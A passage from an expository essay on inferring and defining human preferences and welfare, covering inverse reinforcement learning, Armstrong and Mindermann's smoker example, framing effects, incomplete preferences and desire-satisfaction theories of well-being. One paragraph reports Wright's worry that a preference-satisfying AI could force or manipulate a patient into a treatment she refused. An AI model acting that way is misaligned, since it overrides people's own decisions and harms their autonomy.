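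But whether she wants coffee or solitude matters when the machine is deciding whether to bring her a cup in bed. More evidence can help. If she goes to a crowded café when her coffee maker breaks, she probably wasn't after solitude. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch made this precise in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They assume that a person's choices vary randomly around the best ones, in a way closely related to the choice formula behind reward models. Under that assumption, we can determine her reward function from her behaviour, up to an added constant, if we see her pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different known degrees of patience.

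### The smoker

This solution depends on knowing how people go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what happens when we don't know this. They modelled a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

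Leo smokes at every break. Let U be a utility function that gives smoking 1 and not smoking 0. Each of the following accounts fits his behaviour perfectly:

- Leo's utility function is U, and he does what maximises it. He values smoking, so he smokes.
- Leo's utility function is −U, and he does what *minimises* it. Smoking is worth −1 to him and not smoking 0, so he picks the worse option and smokes.
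- Leo wants to stop and generally acts sensibly, but fails to act on this wish whenever cigarettes are within reach.
- Leo has no preferences at all, and his planner makes him smoke regardless.

A machine that accepts the first account might order him more cigarettes, while one that accepts the third might offer to hide them.

The second account generalises. Any description of a person as a planner plus a reward function has a counterpart in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before using it. Both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour. In fact, *any* reward function can be made to fit the person's behaviour by pairing it with a suitable planner.

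When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The two reversals add almost nothing to that length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Some of the simplest descriptions are useless, such as the one in which Leo wants nothing. A sensible description is probably longer because it has to include the details of his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of these people would have to specify how large the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong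 and Mindermann prove the results about reversed signs and useless descriptions for any reasonable programming language. They also argue that sensible descriptions are longer, but leave this as a conjecture.

Watching Leo for longer won't help, because the proof holds even if the machine can predict everything he will do. Whatever plan the machine follows, some reward function that fits his behaviour makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

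Nobody thinks that people act to get as little as possible of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and they point out that people often reach similar judgements about who is being irrational. They take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, so a machine that infers preferences would need to start with some of them.

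The assumption that people mostly get what they want would rule out the minimiser, but it wouldn't settle Leo's case, because he may mostly get what he wants and still be unable to stop smoking. The result seems to matter most in practice in cases like his, since reasonable people who know him well could disagree about whether he is making a mistake.

### What a machine could assume instead

Most current methods assume a particular structure for people's errors. Under the choice formula, errors are random and larger ones are rarer. Suppose Leo is trying to quit smoking but smokes at 95 of 100 breaks. With β at 1, the formula gives smoking a utility 2.9 units higher than not smoking. If he relapses more often, the estimate rises, so repeated failures to quit are indistinguishable from a strong preference for smoking.

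Researchers can add specific biases to the model. Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer people's preferences together with their tendency to plan only a few steps ahead or to overvalue immediate rewards. These models could identify Leo's third account, but only because someone included that kind of error. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a list of biases depends on what psychologists have discovered, and a model that lacks an important one will lead to wrong conclusions. Other researchers have tried to learn the biases from data, starting from the assumption that people are close to noisily rational.

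Most of us would conclude that Leo wants to stop smoking, because he says so, has bought nicotine patches twice, and looks miserable when he lights up. This conclusion relies on the assumption that people usually know what they prefer and say it. Without that assumption, the proof still applies, because talking and buying patches are also behaviour, and a planner that reverses everything could produce them too. The assumption is plausible in most cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

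Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a third approach, resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. A person who follows a habit saves the effort of planning each action from scratch. A machine that assumes this will not treat people as minimisers, and it can give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply. They also thought that explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

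The second objection is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who use limits on thinking to guide inference about an individual and don't need to suppose that the individual wants what evolution selects for. But they still have to assume how much effort thinking takes, which is no easier to observe than the preference. Leo's smoking is evidence that he values it if he could easily reconsider the habit during any break and doesn't, but it is much weaker evidence if reconsidering takes more effort than he can spare.

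### When choices depend on presentation

So far Leo has at least behaved consistently, but people often don't. A patient may accept an operation if the surgeon says it has a 90% survival rate, and refuse it if the surgeon says it has a 10% death rate. This is called a framing effect, because the choice depends on how someone presents the same options. Ariely's result is similar, since chocolate isn't worth more to people with high social security numbers.

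Framing resembles Sen's apple example in that people reverse their choice when the setting changes. But the number of apples gives the guest a reason to choose differently, while the surgeon's wording gives the patient none. To tell the two cases apart, an observer again has to judge what could reasonably matter to the person.

When people's choices conflict, asking which ones they stand by may not settle what they prefer, because they may not have a stable answer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with Allais's problem, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence condition. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

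Stated preferences also conflict with revealed ones. People say in surveys that they would pay more for fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheapest jar, or they ask an app for science news and mostly click on gossip. Neither kind of evidence is always more reliable. Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they say they would buy, so they can give answers that make them look good. Buyers do have to pay, but they often choose in a hurry, when tempted, or without enough money for what they would rather have.

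### Bernheim and Rangel's criterion

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from inconsistent choices without deciding what the person "really" prefers. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if that person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the options are presented. This criterion gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference when someone's choices are fully consistent, and otherwise keeps only the comparisons on which all the choices agree.

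Suppose Maya eats at an office canteen that offers fruit, cake and rice cakes. She always asks for fruit when she orders in the morning, but always takes cake when she goes to the counter at noon and the cakes are on display. Because she chooses each when the other is available, the criterion doesn't rank fruit against cake. It ranks both above rice cakes, which she never takes when she could have fruit or cake.

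The choice formula would work less well for Maya. If she orders in advance fifty times and goes to the counter fifty times, she picks fruit in half of her choices and cake in the other half. A model that ignores the setting will represent her as indifferent, though she isn't indifferent in the morning or at noon. Making no claim about which she prefers is more accurate, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide where to put the cakes.

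Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard choices the analysts have reason to distrust. If the display tempts Maya into something she would rather avoid, we can ignore what she chooses at the counter and rank fruit above cake. If she underestimates in the morning how hungry she will be, we can ignore her advance orders instead, which puts cake first. We can't determine from her choices alone which of these to discard, so we need other evidence and a view about which conditions make for good decisions. Attempts to recover the ranking she would have if she made no errors have the same problem.

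The criterion has two further limitations. First, a single stray choice removes a comparison. If Maya picks fruit over rice cakes 999 times and then takes a rice cake once, the criterion no longer ranks them, and a machine that records everything people do will find a stray choice for very many pairs of options. Second, the criterion can't detect a mistake that someone makes every time. If Leo has smoked at every recorded opportunity, it ranks smoking above not smoking, as the weak axiom would.

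### Incomplete preferences

Maya at least has a clear preference each time she chooses, but sometimes a person has no preference to infer. Suppose Priya can train as a barrister or as a cellist. She knows a lot about both careers and has thought about them for months, and she prefers neither. She need not be indifferent between them.

Philosophers test for indifference with the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose the barristers' chambers offer Priya another £500 a year. She clearly prefers this to the original offer. If she had been indifferent between the original offer and the cello, the extra £500 should make her prefer law. She still doesn't prefer law to music, so she wasn't indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, meaning that she prefers neither option but doesn't regard them as equally good.

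A single score can't represent such a gap. Suppose the original law offer has a utility of 10 and the sweetened one 10.1. Priya doesn't prefer the cello to the original offer, so the cello's utility can be at most 10. She doesn't prefer the sweetened offer to the cello either, so the cello's utility must be at least 10.1. No number meets both conditions. More precise numbers wouldn't help, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, while Priya neither ranks the cello and the law offer equally nor prefers one to the other.

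One can object that indifference doesn't always carry over in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A person who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them and still much prefer the first cup to the last. But this example depends on differences too small to notice, whereas Priya notices the £500 and wants it.

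A stronger objection is that Priya might have a complete ranking and not know it yet. The entry distinguishes cases where more information or reflection would lead to one particular ranking, cases where it could lead to several, and cases where nothing would settle the matter, such as a choice between the pyramids and the survival of the giant panda. The small-improvement argument shows that Priya's current preferences are incomplete, but not which of these cases she is in. A machine that has to help her now has only her current preferences to work with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that real people have incomplete preferences too.

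Incomplete preferences are hard to detect from choices because people still have to choose between options they don't rank. If Priya takes up the cello, her choice looks like a preference for music. Over several choices, she may also look irrational. She might pick the cello over the sweetened law job, and the original law job over the cello. Since she prefers the sweetened job to the original, these choices form a loop that violates Houthakker's condition, even though she never picked an option she considered worse than the alternative.

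Some methods can represent such gaps. One that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest gives each option several scores, one for each thing the person values. Suppose the original law offer scores 8 for income and 3 for self-expression, the sweetened offer scores 8.1 and 3, and the cello scores 4 and 9. One option ranks above another only when it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The sweetened offer then ranks above the original, but neither offer ranks above or below the cello, which matches what Priya thinks.

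Osmani describes Sen's rule for such cases, which is to choose an option that is *maximal*, meaning that nothing available is better, even if it isn't at least as good as everything else. The original law offer fails this test once the sweetened one is available. The sweetened offer and the cello both pass. A machine that follows the rule can advise Priya to turn down the lower salary, but it has no basis for choosing between the two careers, even with the extra £500. A machine that maximises a single score would have to rank the careers or treat them as exactly equal, and if it treated them as equal, any small bonus would decide between them.

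## Is being better off the same as getting what one prefers?

If a machine knew exactly what each person preferred, would satisfying those preferences make people's lives go better? The question is much older than economics. As the philosopher Heathwood recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Callicles claims in Plato's *Gorgias* that to live well is to let one's desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all, and Socrates argues against him.

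The actual-preference theory is the simplest modern descendant of Callicles's view. It holds that welfare consists in the satisfaction of the preferences people actually have, wise or foolish, and that this satisfaction is not merely a sign or cause of welfare.

### What the theory claims

Philosophers usually state the theory in terms of desires. A preference only compares two options, while a desire for one thing has a strength, which can go into a sum. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version with three claims:

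- Each satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and each frustrated desire is bad.
- How good or bad it is depends only on how strong the desire is.
- The welfare in a life is the sum of these goods and bads.

On Saturday, for example, Tom wants to finish building a chair (strength 6) and to stay dry (strength 2). He finishes it outdoors in the rain, so the day adds 6 − 2 = 4 to his welfare.

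Heathwood counts only *basic* desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. A skier may want snow in the mountains only because she has booked a trip. If she has to cancel, snowfall does her no good. Heathwood also requires that people still want the thing while they have it, so someone who craved a gadget during an advertisement but is tired of it by the time it arrives is no better off for getting it.

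Whether a preference is satisfied doesn't depend on whether the person feels satisfied. Suppose a woman strongly wants her husband not to deceive her, but he does, and she never suspects. Her experiences are the same as if he were honest, yet she isn't getting what she wants. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, uses the desire not to be deceived to distinguish theories on which only experience matters from theories on which the deception makes her life go worse.

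Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) that critics often confuse two ways of comparing whole lives on this approach. On the *ranking version*, the better life is the one the person prefers. On the *summing version*, it is the one with the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting the desires the person would have while living it. The two versions can rank lives differently because someone can prefer a life with less desire satisfaction. Economists who measure welfare by a preference ordering use the ranking version, while Heathwood's three claims give the summing version.

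Parfit explains why we should consider the desires a person would have in each alternative. Suppose he stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad all evening that he did. If he had gone to a party instead, he would have been glad of that. If being glad of a choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. To compare the evenings, we have to ask how glad he would have been in each.

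### Three arguments for the theory

Some people want company and others solitude, and many care more about truth, freedom or achievement than about pleasure. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, considers someone whose life is full of exactly the things she wants, and who thinks it is going well, but who gets little pleasure from it. Insisting that she is badly off seems arrogant. The preference theory can also explain why friendship seems good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants friends. But the argument from people's different wants works better against hedonism than against objective lists, because a list that includes achievement allows one person to achieve something in carpentry and another in chemistry.

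The philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person must be something that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", in a passage quoted in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019). For example, if opera bores a man and always will, it is hard to believe that weekly opera tickets make his life better, even if the singing is excellent.

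This is probably the strongest argument for connecting welfare with desire, but it establishes only that engagement is necessary for a benefit, and the theory also needs it to be sufficient. Perhaps people benefit only when they both want and get things that are worth having. Parfit discusses a combined view of this kind, and Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, suspects that it was the one Parfit found most attractive. The combined view satisfies Railton's condition, but it implies that getting what one wants is not always a benefit.

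The remaining argument is that other people should not overrule a person about that person's own life. The economist John Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy" and held that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for them. But this combines the question of what is good for someone with the question of who has the right to decide.

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright 2023) describes a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be best for her overall. Most of us think doctors should respect her refusal because she has a right to decide what happens to her body, even though refusing doesn't make her better off. She would have that right even if hedonism were the correct theory of welfare. The argument from overruling is therefore a good reason to respect people's choices, but it doesn't support the claim that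 those choices are good for them.

The theory also doesn't guarantee such respect. Wright worries that an AI system built on Russell's plan, which aims to satisfy people's preferences about their whole future lives, would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment and would force or manipulate her into having it. Even if the machine took into account that people strongly prefer not to be manipulated, her protection would depend on how much she minds being manipulated. Wright proposes that a machine should respect her decision first, and then help her with her fear.

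### Mistaken beliefs

Hausman and McPherson reject the theory that being better off is getting what one prefers, partly because people with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for them. Heathwood discusses a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted and will make him ill. He prefers drinking to not drinking, but drinking would be worse for him.

The case is a counterexample to the assumption that whatever a person prefers is better for that person, so it refutes the ranking version, at least when that version uses actual preferences. The usual response is to ask what the person would prefer if he knew about the pollution.

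Heathwood thinks the summing version needs no such change. If the man's thirst has a strength of 5 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 30, drinking gives him 5 − 30 = −25 and staying thirsty gives him −5, so he is better off thirsty. Drinking is good *in itself* for him but bad *all things considered*. The few minutes before the illness would begin go better for him if he drinks, which shows that drinking is good in itself.

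This seems right, but it makes preferences much less useful to economists. The man's choice shows that he wants the water, but not whether the water makes him better off, because that depends on what happens to all his other desires afterwards. An observer who accepts Heathwood's defence can't treat the preferred option as the better one unless they also know that the man foresees the consequences and cares about them enough.

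### Self-sacrifice and commitment

The ranking version also has a problem that doesn't depend on false beliefs. In a case from the philosopher Mark Overvold, a father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He can't afford it, but he has a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over carefully, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he would have got over his guilt about not sending them to the college and had a long and satisfying life.

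The father knew all this and preferred to die. If the life he prefers is the best one for him, he did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to anyone who acts freely and knows the facts, so self-sacrifice would be impossible. Amartya Sen called this "definitional egoism", because it makes everyone selfish by definition.

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two ways of caring about others. With *sympathy*, other people's welfare affects one's own. With *commitment*, a person acts for a reason other than their own welfare, often believing that a different choice would be better for them. Someone who feels ill on hearing that another person is being tortured shows sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act to stop it shows commitment.

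Suppose Ruth and Omar each pay £100 towards a campaign that gets a tortured prisoner released. Ruth had been losing sleep over him, and his release is a great relief to her. Omar had been sleeping well but thought he had a duty to help. In a cost-benefit analysis, each payment would count as evidence of a benefit worth at least £100 to the person who made it. This may be about right for Ruth, but Omar is £100 poorer and otherwise unchanged. Since they made the same choice, nobody could tell from the payments which of them had gained.

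Omar might turn out to enjoy the prisoner's letter of thanks so much that he is glad he paid. Sen allows that a committed choice can also be the best one for the chooser. Omar's choice still counts as commitment if he would have paid even if it had not been best for him, and in that case it is only by luck that the choice is also best for him.

Sen objected to economists' habit of using a single ranking to describe a person's choices, interests and welfare. Someone who really had only one ranking for all three might be consistent, but would be a "rational fool". Better information would not solve the problem, because Omar knew exactly what he was doing.

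The summing version allows for the father's sacrifice. His longer life would have contained decades of satisfied desires, far outweighing his regret about the college, so he gave up a great deal of welfare. Small sacrifices are harder to explain. Heathwood describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full and lets the other have it. She craves the slice all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently. She gave something up, even though she lost no decades of life and seems to have got what she most wanted.

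Heathwood answers by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to bring about, so anyone who acts voluntarily does what they most want. In the sense of *genuine attraction*, people want what appeals to them, and they can voluntarily do things that don't. Heathwood counts only genuine attraction towards welfare. The slice appealed to her and giving it away did not, so she was worse off for giving it away. If she had been delighted to watch her friend eat it, she might have lost nothing.

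Counting only genuine attraction towards welfare fits Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment well. People who help out of sympathy usually find helping attractive, but people can also help out of commitment without feeling any attraction to it. This view makes welfare harder to observe, however. Economists use the behavioural sense of preference because choices reveal it, and Heathwood concedes that people can choose things that don't genuinely attract them. A smoker who resists cigarettes for a month is always doing what he most wants in the behavioural sense, even though he is miserable throughout.

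### The grass-counter

John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, but still prefers to count grass. He hasn't made a mistake, and he isn't sacrificing himself for anyone. The case is therefore an objection to a different premise, that whether satisfying a desire benefits someone doesn't depend on what the desire is for.

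Parfit doesn't think it is an adequate defence to reply that nobody is really like this. A theory of what welfare *is* should also be right about people who don't exist.

Heathwood accepts that the grass-counter is well off, and points out that we could easily harm him by making him stop. Heathwood thinks we resist this conclusion because we also judge lives by how much excellence or achievement they contain. A parent who would hate a daughter to spend her life counting grass may want her both to be well off and to do something worthwhile. Heathwood takes the same view of Parfit's nastier example, a person who most wants to hurt others undetected. He holds that a life can go well for a terrible person, and that this is partly why we find it unjust.

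This reply is consistent but unlikely to convert anyone. An objective list theorist can agree that making the man stop would hurt him and still say that a life without achievement is worse *for him*. The two sides disagree about whether achievement is part of welfare or a separate way of judging a life.

### The drug addict

Parfit's example of the addict is a problem for the summing version. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The rest of your life goes on as before.

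Most people would refuse the injection. But suppose the morning desire has a strength of 50 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. Each day would then add 50 − 5 = 45 to your welfare, so the injection would make you much better off. Parfit finds this implausible. The case is an objection to the premise that adding satisfied desires to a life always makes it better.

Parfit shows that a preference theory of welfare should not ignore all the desires that people would rather not have. Someone in agony has a very strong desire for it to stop, and would rather not have that desire, because without it they would not be in agony. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that the agony isn't bad for them.

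Parfit instead suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or part of a life considered as a whole. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed your global preference not to be an addict, so they don't count again. He also compares fifty superb years with an endless life in which each day is barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit globally prefers the fifty years.

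Heathwood doubts that appealing to global preferences helps with the long life. Most people would prefer a hundred years, each 95% as good, to the fifty superb years, and the longer life contains 1.9 times as much welfare. After ninety steps of doubling the years and making each one 95% as good as before, each day is less than 1% as good as at the start. If every step was an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last life is the best of all. Someone who globally prefers each new life to the one before, but also prefers the first to the last, has preferences that form a loop.

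It is also unclear which preferences count as global. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, and although this hope was plainly important, it wasn't about his whole life. An addict can consider this morning's injection as a whole, just as she can her addiction.

Even if we set this problem aside, the restriction to global preferences leaves three of the other cases unsolved. People can have false beliefs about whole lives, just as they can about rivers. Overvold's father globally preferred the shorter life, so that life would again count as the best one for him. The grass-counter's preference is also global, since it is for a whole life of counting grass.

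Heathwood's own answer depends on whether the injections appeal to the addict. If they don't and she takes them mechanically, she has no genuine desire for them and gains nothing. If they do, she is like someone who loves a morning coffee, since the injections have no side effects and her supply is guaranteed. She then benefits from them even though she wishes she didn't have the habit. The first part of this answer is persuasive, but the second is less so because it lets many small attractions outweigh her considered view of how she wants to live. Anyone drawn to the theory because it defers to people about their own lives will find that hard to accept.

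### The stranger

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge. On the simple theory, the recovery makes *Parfit's* life go better, which is hard to believe. Parfit uses the case to challenge the premise that a desire can be about anything and still count towards the welfare of the person who has it.

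The obvious remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, a view Parfit calls the Success Theory. His example is an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, the theory implies that this isn't bad for the exile, because his desire that they live was about their lives. But if they do badly because he brought them up badly, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit thinks this is true even if they do badly only after his death.

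Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. A football supporter may want her team to win more than anything, and it seems good for her when they do, even though the match isn't about her life.

The restriction also doesn't resolve most of the other cases, because the thirsty man, the addict and the grass-counter all have desires about their own lives. It helps with Overvold's father, whose strongest desire was about his sons, but not with every kind of sacrifice. The philosopher Robert Adams pointed out that people sometimes tell the truth even when doing so does them great harm and benefits no one else. Their desire to be truthful is about their own lives, so the Success Theory counts satisfying it as good for them.

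In his 2005 defence of actual desires, Heathwood leaves the cases of the addict and of self-sacrifice to other papers. He does not answer the case of the stranger, and he says that cases like it make him think the simple theory is probably false. In his 2006 paper, he proposes to count a desire as satisfied only if the person *believes* that it is. On this proposal, Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery because he never hears of it, while the supporter who watches her team win does gain.

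But on this proposal, the woman whose husband deceives her is as well off as if he were honest, because she believes she is getting what she wants. Someone in Nozick's experience machine who believes she has written a great novel is likewise as well off as if she had written it. Heathwood accepts that the theory has become a form of hedonism. He holds that pleasure is the belief that one is getting what one wants, and argues that the best version of the preference theory and the best version of hedonism are the same theory. Anyone who adopted the preference theory because it matters whether people really get what they want, and not only whether they think so, will need another way to handle the case of the stranger.

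## Informed and ideal preferences

If the thirsty man by the river knew about the pollution, he wouldn't want the water. Sobel (2009) gives a similar example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Many philosophers and economists who define welfare by preferences respond to such cases by counting only corrected preferences. On their view, what is good for her is what she would prefer if she knew the facts and thought clearly about them.

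### How much to correct

Fumagalli distinguishes two versions of this view. The *informed* version, from the philosopher James Griffin, counts the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgement. The *ideal* version comes from Harsanyi, who held that a person's "true" preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Other writers describe these ideal conditions as complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning.

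Both versions also require some consistency, since a well-informed person could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ideal version allows no ignorance or inconsistency, while the informed version allows some. How much information the informed version requires can depend on the decision, because people need to know more to choose an operation than to choose a sandwich.

Harsanyi also excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Others object that this confuses what is good for a person with what is morally good. A spiteful man may well be better off when his rival fails, even if nobody ought to help bring that failure about.

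Suppose Elena needs an operation to cure a bad back but refuses it because she fears the pain, like the patient Wright describes. On the actual-preference theory, refusing is better for her because she prefers it.

On the informed version, the answer depends on why Elena is afraid. If she thinks the pain will last for months when it usually lasts two days, learning the facts would probably change her mind, and the operation is better for her. But Wright's patient already knows that the treatment is best for her overall. If Elena knows this too, she has no false belief to correct, and the theorist has to decide whether a judgement made in fear counts as careful.

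The ideal version seems to settle the matter in favor of the operation, since Elena would very likely choose it if she were free of the terror that makes rational choice harder. But this imagined Elena would be spared the weeks of dread that the real Elena would go through beforehand.

### The idealised self as an adviser

What an idealised self wants for itself can be a poor guide to what is good for the actual person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an idealised self who has tasted many good wines and wants an expensive bottle. The actual person can't taste the difference and would waste money by buying it.

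Railton's solution was to identify a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of him "would want himself to want, or to pursue" when considering his actual situation. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk, although clear liquids would help him more. The idealised Lonnie may not be thirsty, but he would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids.

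Suppose the cure would add 10 to Elena's welfare and the dread would subtract 12. A fearless Elena would have the operation herself, because she would gain the 10 and feel no dread. But she would advise the real Elena to refuse it, or to get help with the fear first, because the real Elena's net change would be 10 − 12 = −2. If the dread would subtract only 4, the fearless Elena would advise the real Elena to go ahead.

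These numbers already measure how well Elena's life would go, which is what Railton's account is supposed to explain. Shemmer points out that the adviser needs some standard for adjusging her own wants to the actual person's circumstances. Wanting something for the actual person isn't enough, because she might want leisure for herself and hard work for her counterpart simply to see her counterpart suffer. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since being benevolent means trying to promote someone's welfare.

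### Comparing every possible life

A fully informed adviser would have to know what each life open to a person is like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. Gwern outlines the argument in a forum post, *Against utilitarianism*, and explains that it depends on how the adviser could get this knowledge.

Some of what matters about a life may be impossible to learn without living it. Suppose the adviser lives all the lives in turn and remembers them. Her memories of earlier lives will change how later ones feel, so that falling in love for the first time in a later life, for instance, will no longer feel like the first time. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she never has them all in mind at once. She may judge them differently at different times, and we would need a way to combine her judgements.

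The philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her work. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged. Most people could fully appreciate only one of these lives. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

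Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Gwern describes two other replies. Stephen Campbell suggested that the adviser could compare lives in pairs and produce a rough ranking, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denied that one has to take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Gwern himself thinks Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other moral theory.

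Settling for a rough ranking is reasonable in practice, but anyone who says that the adviser can be wrong has to give up the claim that a person's welfare simply *is* whatever the adviser would want for that person. If that claim were true, the adviser could not be wrong about the person's welfare.

The philosopher David Enoch made a related objection in 2005, which a commenter on Gwern's post quotes. We check the batteries in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, flat batteries wouldn't matter. Similarly, correcting people's preferences makes sense if those preferences are evidence of what is good for them, but it is harder to see why we should correct them if preferences are what make things good.

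A preference theorist could answer that people want the correction themselves. The man by the river wants to quench his thirst without falling ill, so telling him about the pollution helps him get what he already wants. This answer seems right for mistakes about means, but it doesn't justify giving him new ends.

### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati also argued that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, and that the advice of a fully informed self may not do so. In one of Norlin's examples, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser, the fully informed version of herself, needs empathy to know how this feels to them, but the woman lacks empathy. The adviser feels the friends' discomfort and may want her to stop. But the woman may not care about their discomfort, so the adviser's wish may give her no reason to stop. Similarly, someone who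 hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

The philosopher Don Loeb agreed. He thought that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that even the counterpart's wishes *for* that person might have no bearing on the person's good. Shemmer imagines an idealised self who undergoes a religious conversion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The idealised self now wants his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert just for that reason.

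Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that we can count people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motives. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to listen to an adviser who understands kindness. But this doesn't help if she has no such ideal. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that the adviser's views could carry authority if they address the concerns that led us to seek a wider perspective.

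The informed version largely avoids these objections, since Elena can find out how long the pain lasts without becoming someone else. As Norlin notes, Rosati objects to requiring people to know *everything* about their options, and she might accept an account that requires them to know only what they are able to know.

But neither version rules out self-destructive ends. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself. Overvold's father knew all the relevant facts when he chose to die, and the grass-counter's preference doesn't rest on a factual mistake. If Elena refuses the operation because she thinks she deserves to be in pain, learning more about the surgery may not change her mind.

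Some philosophers, including Kant and Parfit, hold that reason also requires people to choose worthwhile ends. Gabriel objects that these philosophers disagree about which ends are worthwhile. A theory that excluded worthless ends would also be harder to distinguish from an objective list theory.

### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar dispute about what to do when people's choices are inconsistent. Many treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to think this agent exists.

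Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

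One proposal they criticise is for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an old survey about medical risks, but the answers contradict each other. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest fitting a model to the answers that includes two common biases, a tendency to misjudge probabilities and a tendency to give losses extra weight. The doctor then sets both biases to zero in the model and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. This assumes that the patient would have a consistent ranking without these biases.

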